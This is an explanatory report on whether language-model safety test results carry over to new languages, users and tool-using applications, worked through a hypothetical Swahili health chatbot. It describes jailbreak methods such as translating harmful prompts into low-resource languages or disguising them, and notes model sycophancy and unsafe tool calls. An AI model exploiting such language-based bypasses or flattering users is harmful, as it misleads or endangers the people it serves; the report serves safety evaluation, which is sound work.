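# Whether language-model safety evidence transfers across languages, user populations and applications

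## What safety evidence is and what changes when a model is used in a new setting

A language model is a computer program, trained on a large body of text, that writes by predicting what comes next. Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. These models can produce harmful text, such as instructions for a weapon or a wrong dose of medicine, so developers train them to avoid it and then test how often the training fails. Most of the safety evidence for a language model comes from those tests.

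Much of this testing takes place in English and covers only written conversation, with prompts from researchers or paid testers. People then use the models in hundreds of languages, and increasingly as agents, which use tools to do things such as send email or move money. A deployment setting is the combination of languages, users, application, tools and surrounding safeguards in which people use a model. The source setting is where testers gathered the evidence, and the target setting is the new one for which somebody wants to claim safety. A result transfers if it also holds in the target setting.

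Other branches of engineering assess safety for a particular setting. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on large language models typically considers questions that aren't tied to a specific application, such as whether a model will explain how to make a bomb. A clinic that wants to offer a chatbot needs to know whether it is safe for its own patients, but most of the evidence it can find is about models in general.

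### How a chat model learns to refuse

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, usually in two stages. In the first, developers show the model example prompts with the answers it should give, and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. Most of the examples are ordinary, but some pair a harmful prompt with a polite refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which refusals made up only about 5% of the examples, and the model then responded safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

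In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a second program called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The documentation for one model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes the data behind these scores. The developers collected pairs of answers to the same harmful prompt and labelled the safe one "chosen" and the unsafe one "rejected". They obtained some of the unsafe answers with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

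What a model learns this way can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave the company's o3 model two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the request opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Their new training method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores, so an answer that scores 0 for safety earns nothing however helpful it is. This bases training more on the answer than on the request. But the training prompts are still finite, and only testing can show whether what the model learned carries over to requests unlike them.

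### What a benchmark score measures

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the basic procedure for testing a model's safety. Testers send the model a list of potentially harmful requests, collect its responses, and have a separate language model, the model judge, sort them into harmful and not harmful. The main result is the share of responses judged harmful. This is one kind of unsafe rate, the share of responses, conversations or tasks in which the model does something the test counts as harmful.

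AILuminate, a public benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, works this way on a large scale. MLCommons has written over 24,000 prompts per language across twelve categories of hazard, and keeps half of them private so that developers cannot practise on them. Each test is one prompt and one reply, and several safety models together judge the replies. A grade of "Good" means between half and one and a half times as many violations as a reference built from two small, freely available models. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* states that the result is about a naive or moderately knowledgeable user, with malicious or vulnerable intent, who types English text to a general-purpose chat model.

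The definition of a violation matters as much as the number of violations. Under the AILuminate rule, medical advice counts as a violation mainly when it comes without a disclaimer. As worded, the rule could let a wrong dose pass if a disclaimer followed it. That may be sensible for a general chatbot, but someone about to run a health service would want a different rule. MLCommons warns that its tests have only "negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a weakness, but a good score does not show that a model is safe.

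Changing the prompts can raise the rate of unsafe responses tenfold. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, gave four models 538 plain questions and statements on risky subjects, all in Chinese, and 8,877 versions that disguised the same content through devices such as acrostics. The models gave unsafe responses to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the plain prompts and to between 11.68% and 30.05% of the disguised ones. Each range describes how the models respond to a certain kind of user, so neither is their "true" unsafe rate.

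The measured rate of harmful responses also depends on how the judge model's instructions are worded. Zhang tested twelve wordings while keeping the judge model, the definition of harm and the responses from six models fixed. The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. Without human labels, Zhang could not say which wording was right. Writing better rules for each new setting may not solve this. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found them broadly unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety differed from what the judge already tended to assume.

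### The bare model and the deployed product

A bare model is the trained network by itself. A deployed product adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the company places before every conversation), filters that check requests or answers, and often memory or web search. These additions can change a system's safety grade. In the English AILuminate results, Mistral Large, a model from 2024, earned "Fair" alone and "Good" with a filter on its output.

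Researchers mostly test models through an API, which lets developers send prompts from their own software, whereas the public mostly uses chatbot interfaces. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to both within seconds of each other, testing seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks. Models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. The widest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. For the five systems whose system prompts had circulated publicly, adding those prompts to the API requests reduced the average gap, regardless of direction, only from 6.5 points to 6.4.

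The companies do not disclose exactly which version of a model each channel uses, so part of the difference may come from the models themselves. This matters little to someone choosing a product, because the API score does not describe the product either way.

There is no standard correction for the difference between testing a model through its API and testing it in a chat product. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) described the same quarrel to a chatbot twice, once from each party's side, and counted how often it told both parties they were right. The products were generally more sycophantic than the APIs across the study's measures, but DeepSeek told both parties they were right in 43% of cases in the product and 82.3% through the API. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations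 with a simulated user drifting into delusion or conspiracy theories. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat product, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less. When they retested the same API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had reversed, so safety results also need to include the test date.

Companies put very different amounts of protection into these outer layers. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts, counted an average of 62.3 protective instructions per Anthropic product and 2.0 per product from the company Venice, whose prompts contained more instructions that worked against users than for them. A business that uses a model through an API and writes its own system prompt starts without the instructions in the developer's own chat product.

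Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues for the general claim in its title, comparing a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it. The two sides disagree about where to put safeguards. On the separate question of what a test result covers, the measurements favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Even when refusal training is entirely inside the model, the unsafe rate that testers record is a result of the model, the prompts, the judge and the product layers together.

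### The safety case and its scope

Test results justify releasing a system only if an argument connects them to that decision. In aviation and nuclear power, that argument is often a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe enough in a given operational context". It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

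When a model is used in a new setting, the most important part of its safety case is the scope. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to specify the system, its intended use, which later changes the case already allows for and which require an updated case. They also want it to list time limits, assumptions and excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim that a system is safe provided that it handles only text from the company's own data and only authorised staff use it. If the company opens that system to the public, the claim no longer applies, even though nothing has disproved it, and the company has no safety claim for the public use.

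In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use the term distribution shift for a difference between the environment after release and the environment of the tests. In one of their examples, users collectively put more effort into finding jailbreaks than the testers did, even though no new language or tool is involved. They also count people, such as the contractors who review flagged conversations, as part of the system. This matters when a model is used in a new language, because reviewers who read only English give no protection there.

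The job of arguing that a model is safe in a new setting can fall to the organisation that uses it there. In a worked example in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a firm called RobotCorp runs Google's Gemini 2.5 inside its own software to write and submit code, and vouches for "the configured instance, and not the model". England's health service already divides the work between manufacturer and user for health software in general. Shahidipour (2026), in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971*, explains that the manufacturer must prepare and share a clinical safety case, and that the hospital or practice must then assess the risks of using the product in its own setting, including local workflow, staff training and connections to other systems. The manufacturer's report informs that assessment but does not replace it. NHS England's *National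 review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives artificial intelligence as one reason for revising both standards, which do not yet deal adequately with its risks.

### Three kinds of change

The language can change, as when a parent asks in Swahili how much paracetamol a small child may have, but the testers asked only in English. The users can change too. Advice on skipping meals that is harmless for most adults may be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder, and a judge who sees only the text cannot tell which of them asked. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares scores that ignore the user with scores for specific user profiles.

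The application changes when, for example, a model that used to suggest email replies begins to send them. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, and good behaviour in text may not carry over to them. *RAIL Guard* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on both. GPT-5.3 was unsafe less often than GPT-5.2 in text (9.4% against 17.0%) but more often in tool calls (16.8% against 8.0%). A buyer comparing only their text scores would therefore have chosen the model with about twice the rate of unsafe tool calls.

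The changes tend to happen together. In a hypothetical case that later sections return to, a company runs a health-information chatbot in English and has tested it with English prompts in a chat window. It now wants to offer the chatbot to Swahili speakers in Kenya and give it tools for booking appointments and ordering repeat prescriptions. The chatbot would then face a new language, new patients and a new health system, and its mistakes could include wrong pharmacy orders as well as bad text.

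### Share times rate

A single piece of arithmetic shows how such changes reach the overall unsafe rate. Divide all use of the chatbot into strata, slices of use that testers measure and report separately, such as medication questions asked in Swahili. Each stratum has a share of total use, *w*, and an unsafe rate, *r*. The shares add up to 1, and the overall rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose that 90% of the English questions put to the hypothetical chatbot are everyday ones, which get unsafe answers 0.1% of the time, and 10% are about medication, which get unsafe answers 2% of the time. The overall unsafe rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%, or 0.29%. In Kenya, the prescription tool might attract many more people with questions about their medicines, and the model might also be less safe in Swahili.

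| Situation | From everyday questions | From medication questions | Overall unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix (90/10), original rates | 0.09% | 0.20% | 0.29% |
| Original mix (90/10), doubled rates | 0.18% | 0.40% | 0.58% |
| New mix (60/40), original rates | 0.06% | 0.80% | 0.86% |
| New mix (60/40), doubled rates | 0.12% | 1.60% | 1.72% |

The new mix alone nearly triples the overall unsafe rate, even though the model answers each kind of question as safely as before. In this example, changing the mix raises the overall rate more than doubling every unsafe rate would. A company that repeated its English tests in Swahili and found identical rates for each kind of question could still get the overall Swahili rate wrong if it assumed that each kind was as common as in English.

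Multiplying the overall rate by the number of questions gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this as a first approximation. Over 100,000 questions, a rate of 0.29% gives 290 unsafe answers and a rate of 1.72% gives 1,720. The approximation assumes that failures are independent and conditions are fixed, so it does not describe users who adapt their prompts once they find one that works. It also counts a missing disclaimer the same as a fatal dose, which is a good reason to report the strata beside the total.

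The prescription tool also adds a stratum that the English chatbot did not have, placing orders, and the company has no measured rate for it. The company could test ordering, in which case it would need to decide how many tests are enough, or it could try to argue that ordering resembles something it has already tested. Until it does one or the other, the formula is missing a value. If orders make up 5% of use, they could add between 0 and 5 percentage points to the overall rate, which is estimated at 0.29% from the English tests.

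## Listing the evidence that exists and stating the claim to be made

The company that wants to take its English health chatbot to Kenya can start by listing the safety results it already has. These include its own results and those from the developer of the underlying model, which usually publishes them in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. The company should note the language, users, task and exact model version for each result. It can then see which parts of the Kenyan service have no results.

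### What system cards cover

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes safety tests on harmful requests, in single messages and in longer conversations, and on child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, political bias and elections. The agent tests cover malicious coding, malicious computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. These agent tests concern people who set out to misuse or attack an agent, so they don't cover cases where nobody does either, such as a chatbot ordering the wrong tablets for a patient.

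The card covers multilingual performance under capabilities rather than safety. The two tests there, GMMLU and MILU, measure how well the model answers exam-style questions in various languages, not whether it refuses harmful requests in them. Anthropic also warns that "Output quality varies by language". The safety headings name types of request rather than languages, so a buyer has to look under each heading to find which languages its figures cover, and ask Anthropic where that is unclear.

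Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic calls the model's results on its standard safety tests "broadly comparable" to those of Claude Opus 5, but some categories improved and others got worse. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless replies to single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, although Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production. A health company would care more about the result on illegal substances than about the overall comparison.

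OpenAI tests one group of users separately, those under 18. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers agents, jailbreaks, prompt injection and health, and includes mental-health conversations with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, adds a test called MentalHealthBench. These tests group users by age and state of mind, so a buyer cannot learn from them how the model treats a Swahili speaker who shares a phone with relatives and lives far from a clinic.

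Anthropic has sometimes stated which languages it used in its safety tests. In 2025 it ran the single-message tests for Claude Opus 4.1 "in English only", and 98.76% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless. The later Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, with minimal differences across seven languages, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to that model's card.

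A buyer should ask how large a "minimal" difference is. If 97.84% of replies are harmless, 2.16% are unsafe, and a language that scored only two points lower would have nearly twice the unsafe rate. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 1.4 points higher than Mythos Preview on the same measure, but Mythos Preview gave nearly three times as many unsafe replies.

All these percentages are shares of replies to requests that break the developer's rules. Few parents asking about paracetamol send such requests. The danger for them is that the chatbot answers a legitimate question with the wrong dose, which a refusal test cannot detect. HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, is more relevant to the Kenyan chatbot. OpenAI reports HealthBench results in a chapter on health, while Anthropic puts them with its capability results, where someone reading only the safety chapters would miss them.

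The company also has to check which configuration the developer tested. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests for the 5.1 release on Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations can use directly. The public gets Fable 5.1, the same model with added safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, as Anthropic had also found for Claude Opus 5 in July. The Kenyan chatbot, however, would run on the company's own instructions.

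A company that writes only "GPT-6" or "Claude" in its list of evidence will not know a few months later which model a result belongs to, because new versions arrive quickly. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September, the October update on the 7th, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic replaced the 5.1 pair on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The card for the new pair again has chapters on harmful requests and on agents, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews one by one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

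### Public benchmarks and the New Delhi commitments

Public benchmarks provide little of the missing evidence for Swahili. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a review by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) MLCommons offers its AILuminate benchmark in English, French and Chinese and plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese, but not Swahili. A more promising source is a joint exercise by government testing bodies, led by Singapore and including Kenya, which translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages.

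At a summit in India in February 2026, AI companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, which are voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The signatories include global companies and Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*). One of the two commitments, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", commits companies to working with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures (Construction World, *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*).

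Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, read this as a clear but nonbinding requirement that model providers carry out multilingual evaluations. They call it the first of its kind. It gives the company in Kenya a reason to ask its supplier for Swahili results, but it does not supply those results. The company also needs to know how common each kind of question is. The other commitment, on sharing anonymised and aggregated information about how people use AI, might eventually help, because figures by country and topic would give the company a starting estimate.

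### Ordinary use, comparison with English, and attack

A company that says its chatbot is safe in Swahili could mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence. It might mean that few ordinary conversations go wrong, that the chatbot is no less safe in Swahili than in English, or that people who try to make the chatbot do harm will rarely succeed.

A claim about ordinary use should name the users, the harm and a limit. For example, a company might claim that when adults in Kenya ask about medicines in Swahili, fewer than 1 answer in 200 contains an error that could injure someone. The evidence for this is a set of realistic conversations, with each kind of question weighted by its share of use. An average suits the claim because ordinary users do not choose their language or wording to make the model fail. If the model often answers a rare kind of question badly, this affects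 only the people who ask it. The company may still want a separate limit for that kind of question, since the average could be acceptable while parents of infants regularly received bad advice.

A comparison claim is about the difference between two rates. To support it, the company needs equivalent requests in both languages, the same definition of harm, and a margin set in advance, such as half a percentage point. It also needs a judge that is equally good in both languages. Suppose 2% of English answers and 4% of Swahili answers are unsafe, but the judge catches every unsafe answer in English and only half of those in Swahili. The company would measure 2% in both and conclude that the chatbot was no worse in Swahili.

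Even a sound comparison with English establishes little if the English rate is already too high, and English is not always the safer language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo et al., 2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages, which have little training text available. Equal rates also do not imply equal harm. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same output may be low-risk in one country and dangerous in another, for instance where controls on biological materials are weak. Similarly, if the chatbot's reply relies on a pharmacist to catch a mistake, it is riskier where people can buy the medicine without seeing one.

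Attackers can choose the language, so an average misleads here. Suppose that a model understands ten languages. In nine of them, which make up 99.5% of use, an attack succeeds 1% of the time. In the tenth, which makes up the other 0.5%, it succeeds 20% of the time. The average, weighted by use, is

0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 20% ≈ 1.1%

An attacker who picks the tenth language succeeds 20% of the time, about eighteen times the average rate. An attacker who does not know which language is weakest can try all ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99⁹ × 0.80, or about 27%.

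An attacker can use translation software to write in Swahili, without speaking the language or living in Kenya. If the English chatbot already accepted messages in Swahili, attackers could use Swahili against it before the Kenyan launch, and the company's earlier claim about attacks should have covered that. The launch changes what an attacker can gain, since a successful attack could now produce a prescription order.

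Nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth. The Forum suggests tiers, with full testing for high-priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for low-resource ones, but it wants broader coverage for attacks than for ordinary use. Attackers can also mix languages in one message or write a language in a different script, so the weakest point may be a combination that no list of languages would include. Testers also have to measure which language is weakest, because the results from Koyejo and colleagues show that it is not necessarily the one with the least training text.

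For the most serious attacks, the Forum would have testers ask whether a reply helps the attacker do more than they could have done otherwise, which is harder to answer than whether it breaks the rules. Testers then need a baseline for what someone could find in the same language without the model. Under this standard, a Swahili reply that breaks the developer's rules but contains nothing useful would count as harmless, although a refusal test would count it as unsafe.

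A single overall score can make these claims hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with the firm's own adversarial test. The index measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Such an index may help a buyer shortlist models, but someone worried about attacks needs the adversarial result by itself.

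### Whether benchmarks that name the same harm measure the same thing

Once the company has chosen its claim, it will want to find published scores that match, perhaps by looking for a benchmark category with a similar name. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how far such labels can be trusted. They used five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from the usage policies of major AI providers. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, meaning the judge model together with its instructions, scale and cut-off. The researchers ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Three of the models had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse, and six were versions that other developers had trained further, some for finance or medicine.

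Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that answer, so differences between scorers came from the grading alone. The results below are for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | What it treats as unsafe | Unsafe rate on the same answers |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any sort of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | about 45% |
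| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | A score of 4 or 5 out of 5 for helping with a policy violation | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

None of these scorers is simply wrong. A general explanation of how data breaches expose private information might raise an ethical concern without containing specific harmful detail. But readers could not tell from "12% unsafe" for one model and "45% unsafe" for another which model was safer.

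Across the study, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompts. The pattern held for 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample is small. The finding is consistent with the tenfold increase that Yang and colleagues got by disguising their prompts, since all five benchmarks in this study make broadly similar requests.

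The researchers then asked whether benchmarks agree about a particular harm. They ranked the 13 models within each category and calculated how closely the rankings matched, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, their privacy rankings should match each other better than either matches the fraud ranking in its own benchmark.

Only four of ten categories passed this test, all by small margins. Agreement between fraud rankings from different benchmarks was 0.84, compared with 0.81 between rankings for fraud and other harms within one benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. The results for political campaigning and hate were almost as poor. The high figures are probably due partly to the choice of models, since a model with its refusals removed tends to look unsafe on any test. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe the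 analysis as exploratory, and categories with the same label may cover somewhat different prompts. Even so, the privacy result is a strong reason not to treat two "privacy" scores as the same measurement.

This matters for the health chatbot because it would handle medical records. A good privacy score on one benchmark gives little reason to expect a good score on another, and even less reason to expect good behaviour with Kenyan patients' records. None of the ten categories was medical advice. The closest was financial advice, where different benchmarks matched at 0.63, well below the figure for fraud. Specialised models were also hard to rank. Meditron3, a medical model, moved six places in a ranking of 13 depending on the combination of prompts and scorer, while the safest and least safe models mostly stayed in place.

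The company should record the scorer beside each result in its list, including the judge's instructions and the cut-off, and read the result for the relevant category before the total. If it has kept the answers from its English tests, it can have them regraded under the definition of harm it plans to use in Kenya. Regrading is much cheaper than rerunning the tests, and it shows how much of any later difference comes from the new definition rather than the new language.

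### The differences between the English chatbot and the Kenyan service

The company can now list the differences between its English tests and the service it wants to launch. For each difference, it needs a test, an argument that the difference does not matter, or a change to the service that removes it. For example, launching without the prescription tool would remove the risk of wrong orders, but the model could still give wrong doses in text. The details below are assumptions about the hypothetical case, and a real company would check them with Kenyan patients and clinicians.

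| What differs | English tests (source) | Kenyan service (target) | Claims it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Standard written English | Swahili, often mixed with English, with informal spelling | All three |
| Users | Researchers and paid testers | Patients, and relatives asking for them, sometimes on a shared phone | Ordinary use |
| Mix of questions | 10% about medication | Perhaps 40% about medication | Ordinary use |
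| Health system | Medicine names, rules and emergency services familiar from English-language sources | Kenyan brands, clinics, pharmacy practice and emergency services | Ordinary use, comparison |
| Tools | None | Appointment booking and repeat prescriptions | Ordinary use, attack |
| Material the model reads | The user's messages | Messages, clinic records and replies from pharmacy software | Ordinary use, attack |
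| What an attacker can gain | Harmful text | Harmful text, medicines and other people's records | Attack |
| Filters and human reviewers | Tested on English, with reviewers who read English | Untested on Swahili, with reviewers who may not read it | All three |
| Grading | An English judge and a general definition of harm | A Swahili judge and a definition from Kenyan clinicians | All three |
| Model and instructions | The version and system prompt at the time of the tests | The version at launch, with new instructions for Swahili and for the tools | All three |

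## How well safety training done in English holds in other languages

If refusal training worked equally well in every language, the company could reuse its English results on harmful requests and test only what is specific to Kenya, such as medicine names. Researchers have compared models' safety across languages since 2023, and models did very badly in low-resource languages in early tests. Several newer models do much better, and some are least safe in English.

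### The first measurements

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages, including Swahili. They distinguished users who bypass a model's safeguards by accident, just by writing in another language, from users who deliberately combine another language with a jailbreak. In the deliberate attacks, ChatGPT gave unsafe output 80.92% of the time and GPT-4 40.71%. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that four widely used models all gave unsafe output more often in every other language tested than in English.

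Yong and colleagues, also in 2023, translated harmful English prompts and sent them to GPT-4. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and reported that this method could succeed 79% of the time with low-resource languages and less than 15% with high-resource ones.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *The Language Barrier*. They translated one set of harmful prompts into 19 languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the replies back into English for grading. Between 0% and 2% of replies were harmful in high-resource languages such as Spanish and Chinese, compared with 25% to 38% in low-resource ones such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese.

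Shen and colleagues also measured how much safety training helps in each group of languages, using Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, says the training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages and only 20% in low-resource ones, but mistakenly credits the result to Deng and colleagues. The figures below are Shen and colleagues' own, for Llama 2 before safety training and for the chat version Meta released.

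| Harmful rate | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After safety training | 35.6% | 57.0% |
| Difference | 41.8 points | 23.4 points |

The paper gives the high-resource difference as 44.8 points, which is 35.6 subtracted from 80.4, the starting rate for the low-resource languages. The other high-resource differences in the same table are also three points too large. The correct reductions are about 42 percentage points (54% of the starting rate) in high-resource languages and 23 points (29%) in low-resource languages, so safety training still helped much more in high-resource languages.

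A bigger problem with the comparison is that the harmful rate in this study excludes nonsensical and off-topic replies. Meta's Llama 2 chat model gave a relevant reply to 90.8% of prompts in high-resource languages but only 36.8% in low-resource ones. Multiplying the harmful rate by the share of relevant replies gives a rough estimate of harmful replies as a share of all replies, which is 32% in high-resource languages and 21% in low-resource ones. By this measure, Llama 2 produced less harmful text in low-resource languages, because it so often failed to follow the request. GPT-4's gap remains after the same correction. In Igbo, for instance, about 27% of all replies were harmful (38% × 72%), still far above the 2% or less in high-resource languages.

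### Ten languages tested by government institutes

The joint exercise led by Singapore is closer to what the company needs because it covered Swahili. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by Vij, Chua and colleagues, describes how the institutes translated 699 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, though some languages got only part of the set. Native speakers checked the translations. The full set had 251 jailbreak prompts, 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless.

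The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and published the results under the names Model A and Model B. A model and a human graded the replies, and the human's verdict counted when they disagreed. An acceptable reply had to be both relevant and safe, so a garbled reply could fail without being dangerous. One model, asked in Telugu about a Japanese man's family, wrote partly in English about where Reese Witherspoon was born.

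On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Results were generally slightly better in English, with the other languages within about 10 to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese also had lower rates than English, so the gap wasn't limited to low-resource languages.

Safety varied widely by type of harm. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. Both did best on intellectual property in most languages. On privacy, they did worse in English than in other languages, with acceptability about 8% below the best language for Model A and 14% below for Model B. A common failure in English was to warn about privacy and then supply the information anyway.

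In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points on the same type of harm. That is larger than the typical gap between languages, which suggests the company's choice of model could matter more than the change of language.

The Canadian testers found about as many prompts with an acceptable English reply and an unacceptable Cantonese one as the other way round. Their Cantonese set was small and contained no jailbreaks, but the result suggests that a chatbot could have the same unsafe rate in two languages, such as Swahili and English, and still fail on different questions in each.

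Vij and colleagues call their results indicative. They analysed a single run in each language, and few people checked the grading. For the jailbreak prompts, they pasted the system and user messages into one block of text, which made it harder for the models to distinguish the system's instructions from the user's. Both models are also well behind current ones.

### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

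A model's overall failure rate in Swahili doesn't show why it failed. The model may be weak in every language, some prompts may be difficult, or something may go wrong with a particular prompt only in Swahili. Koyejo and colleagues at Stanford tried to separate these causes with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. In their study, the language model is the student, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer.

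One study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek on the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages. It ran most models at four levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered each prompt ten times, which gave about 1.9 million responses for GPT-5.2 to grade.

Most of the 16 models were smaller or faster versions from each company:

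- OpenAI: GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini
- Anthropic: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude 3 Haiku
- Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, four versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash
- xAI: four versions of Grok 4 and 4.1
- DeepSeek: its standard chat model

The equation for the probability of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Term | Depends on | Meaning |
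|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general, with English as the reference |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | Prompt | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Language | Extra difficulty that the language adds to every prompt |
| τ | Prompt and language | Extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, beyond everything above |
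| α | Prompt | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has θ = 1.5 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 2. In English the equation gives σ(3), a 95% chance of a safe reply. In Swahili the model is slightly weaker (δ = −0.2) and the language slightly harder (γ = 0.3), so the chance is σ(2), or 88%. If this prompt is also especially hard in Swahili (τ = 1), the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%. A tester who saw only the Swahili average would miss this prompt's lower chance of a safe reply.

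The data alone cannot determine all of these terms, because adding 0.5 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.5 from every Swahili τ would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts on which models behaved similarly across languages, kept τ close to zero for those, and assumed that most other values of τ are small. Their method can choose the wrong prompts. In a simulation where half of all prompts were harder outside English and none were easier, it chose worse than chance, although it did better than chance when the simulated data followed the pattern in their real data.

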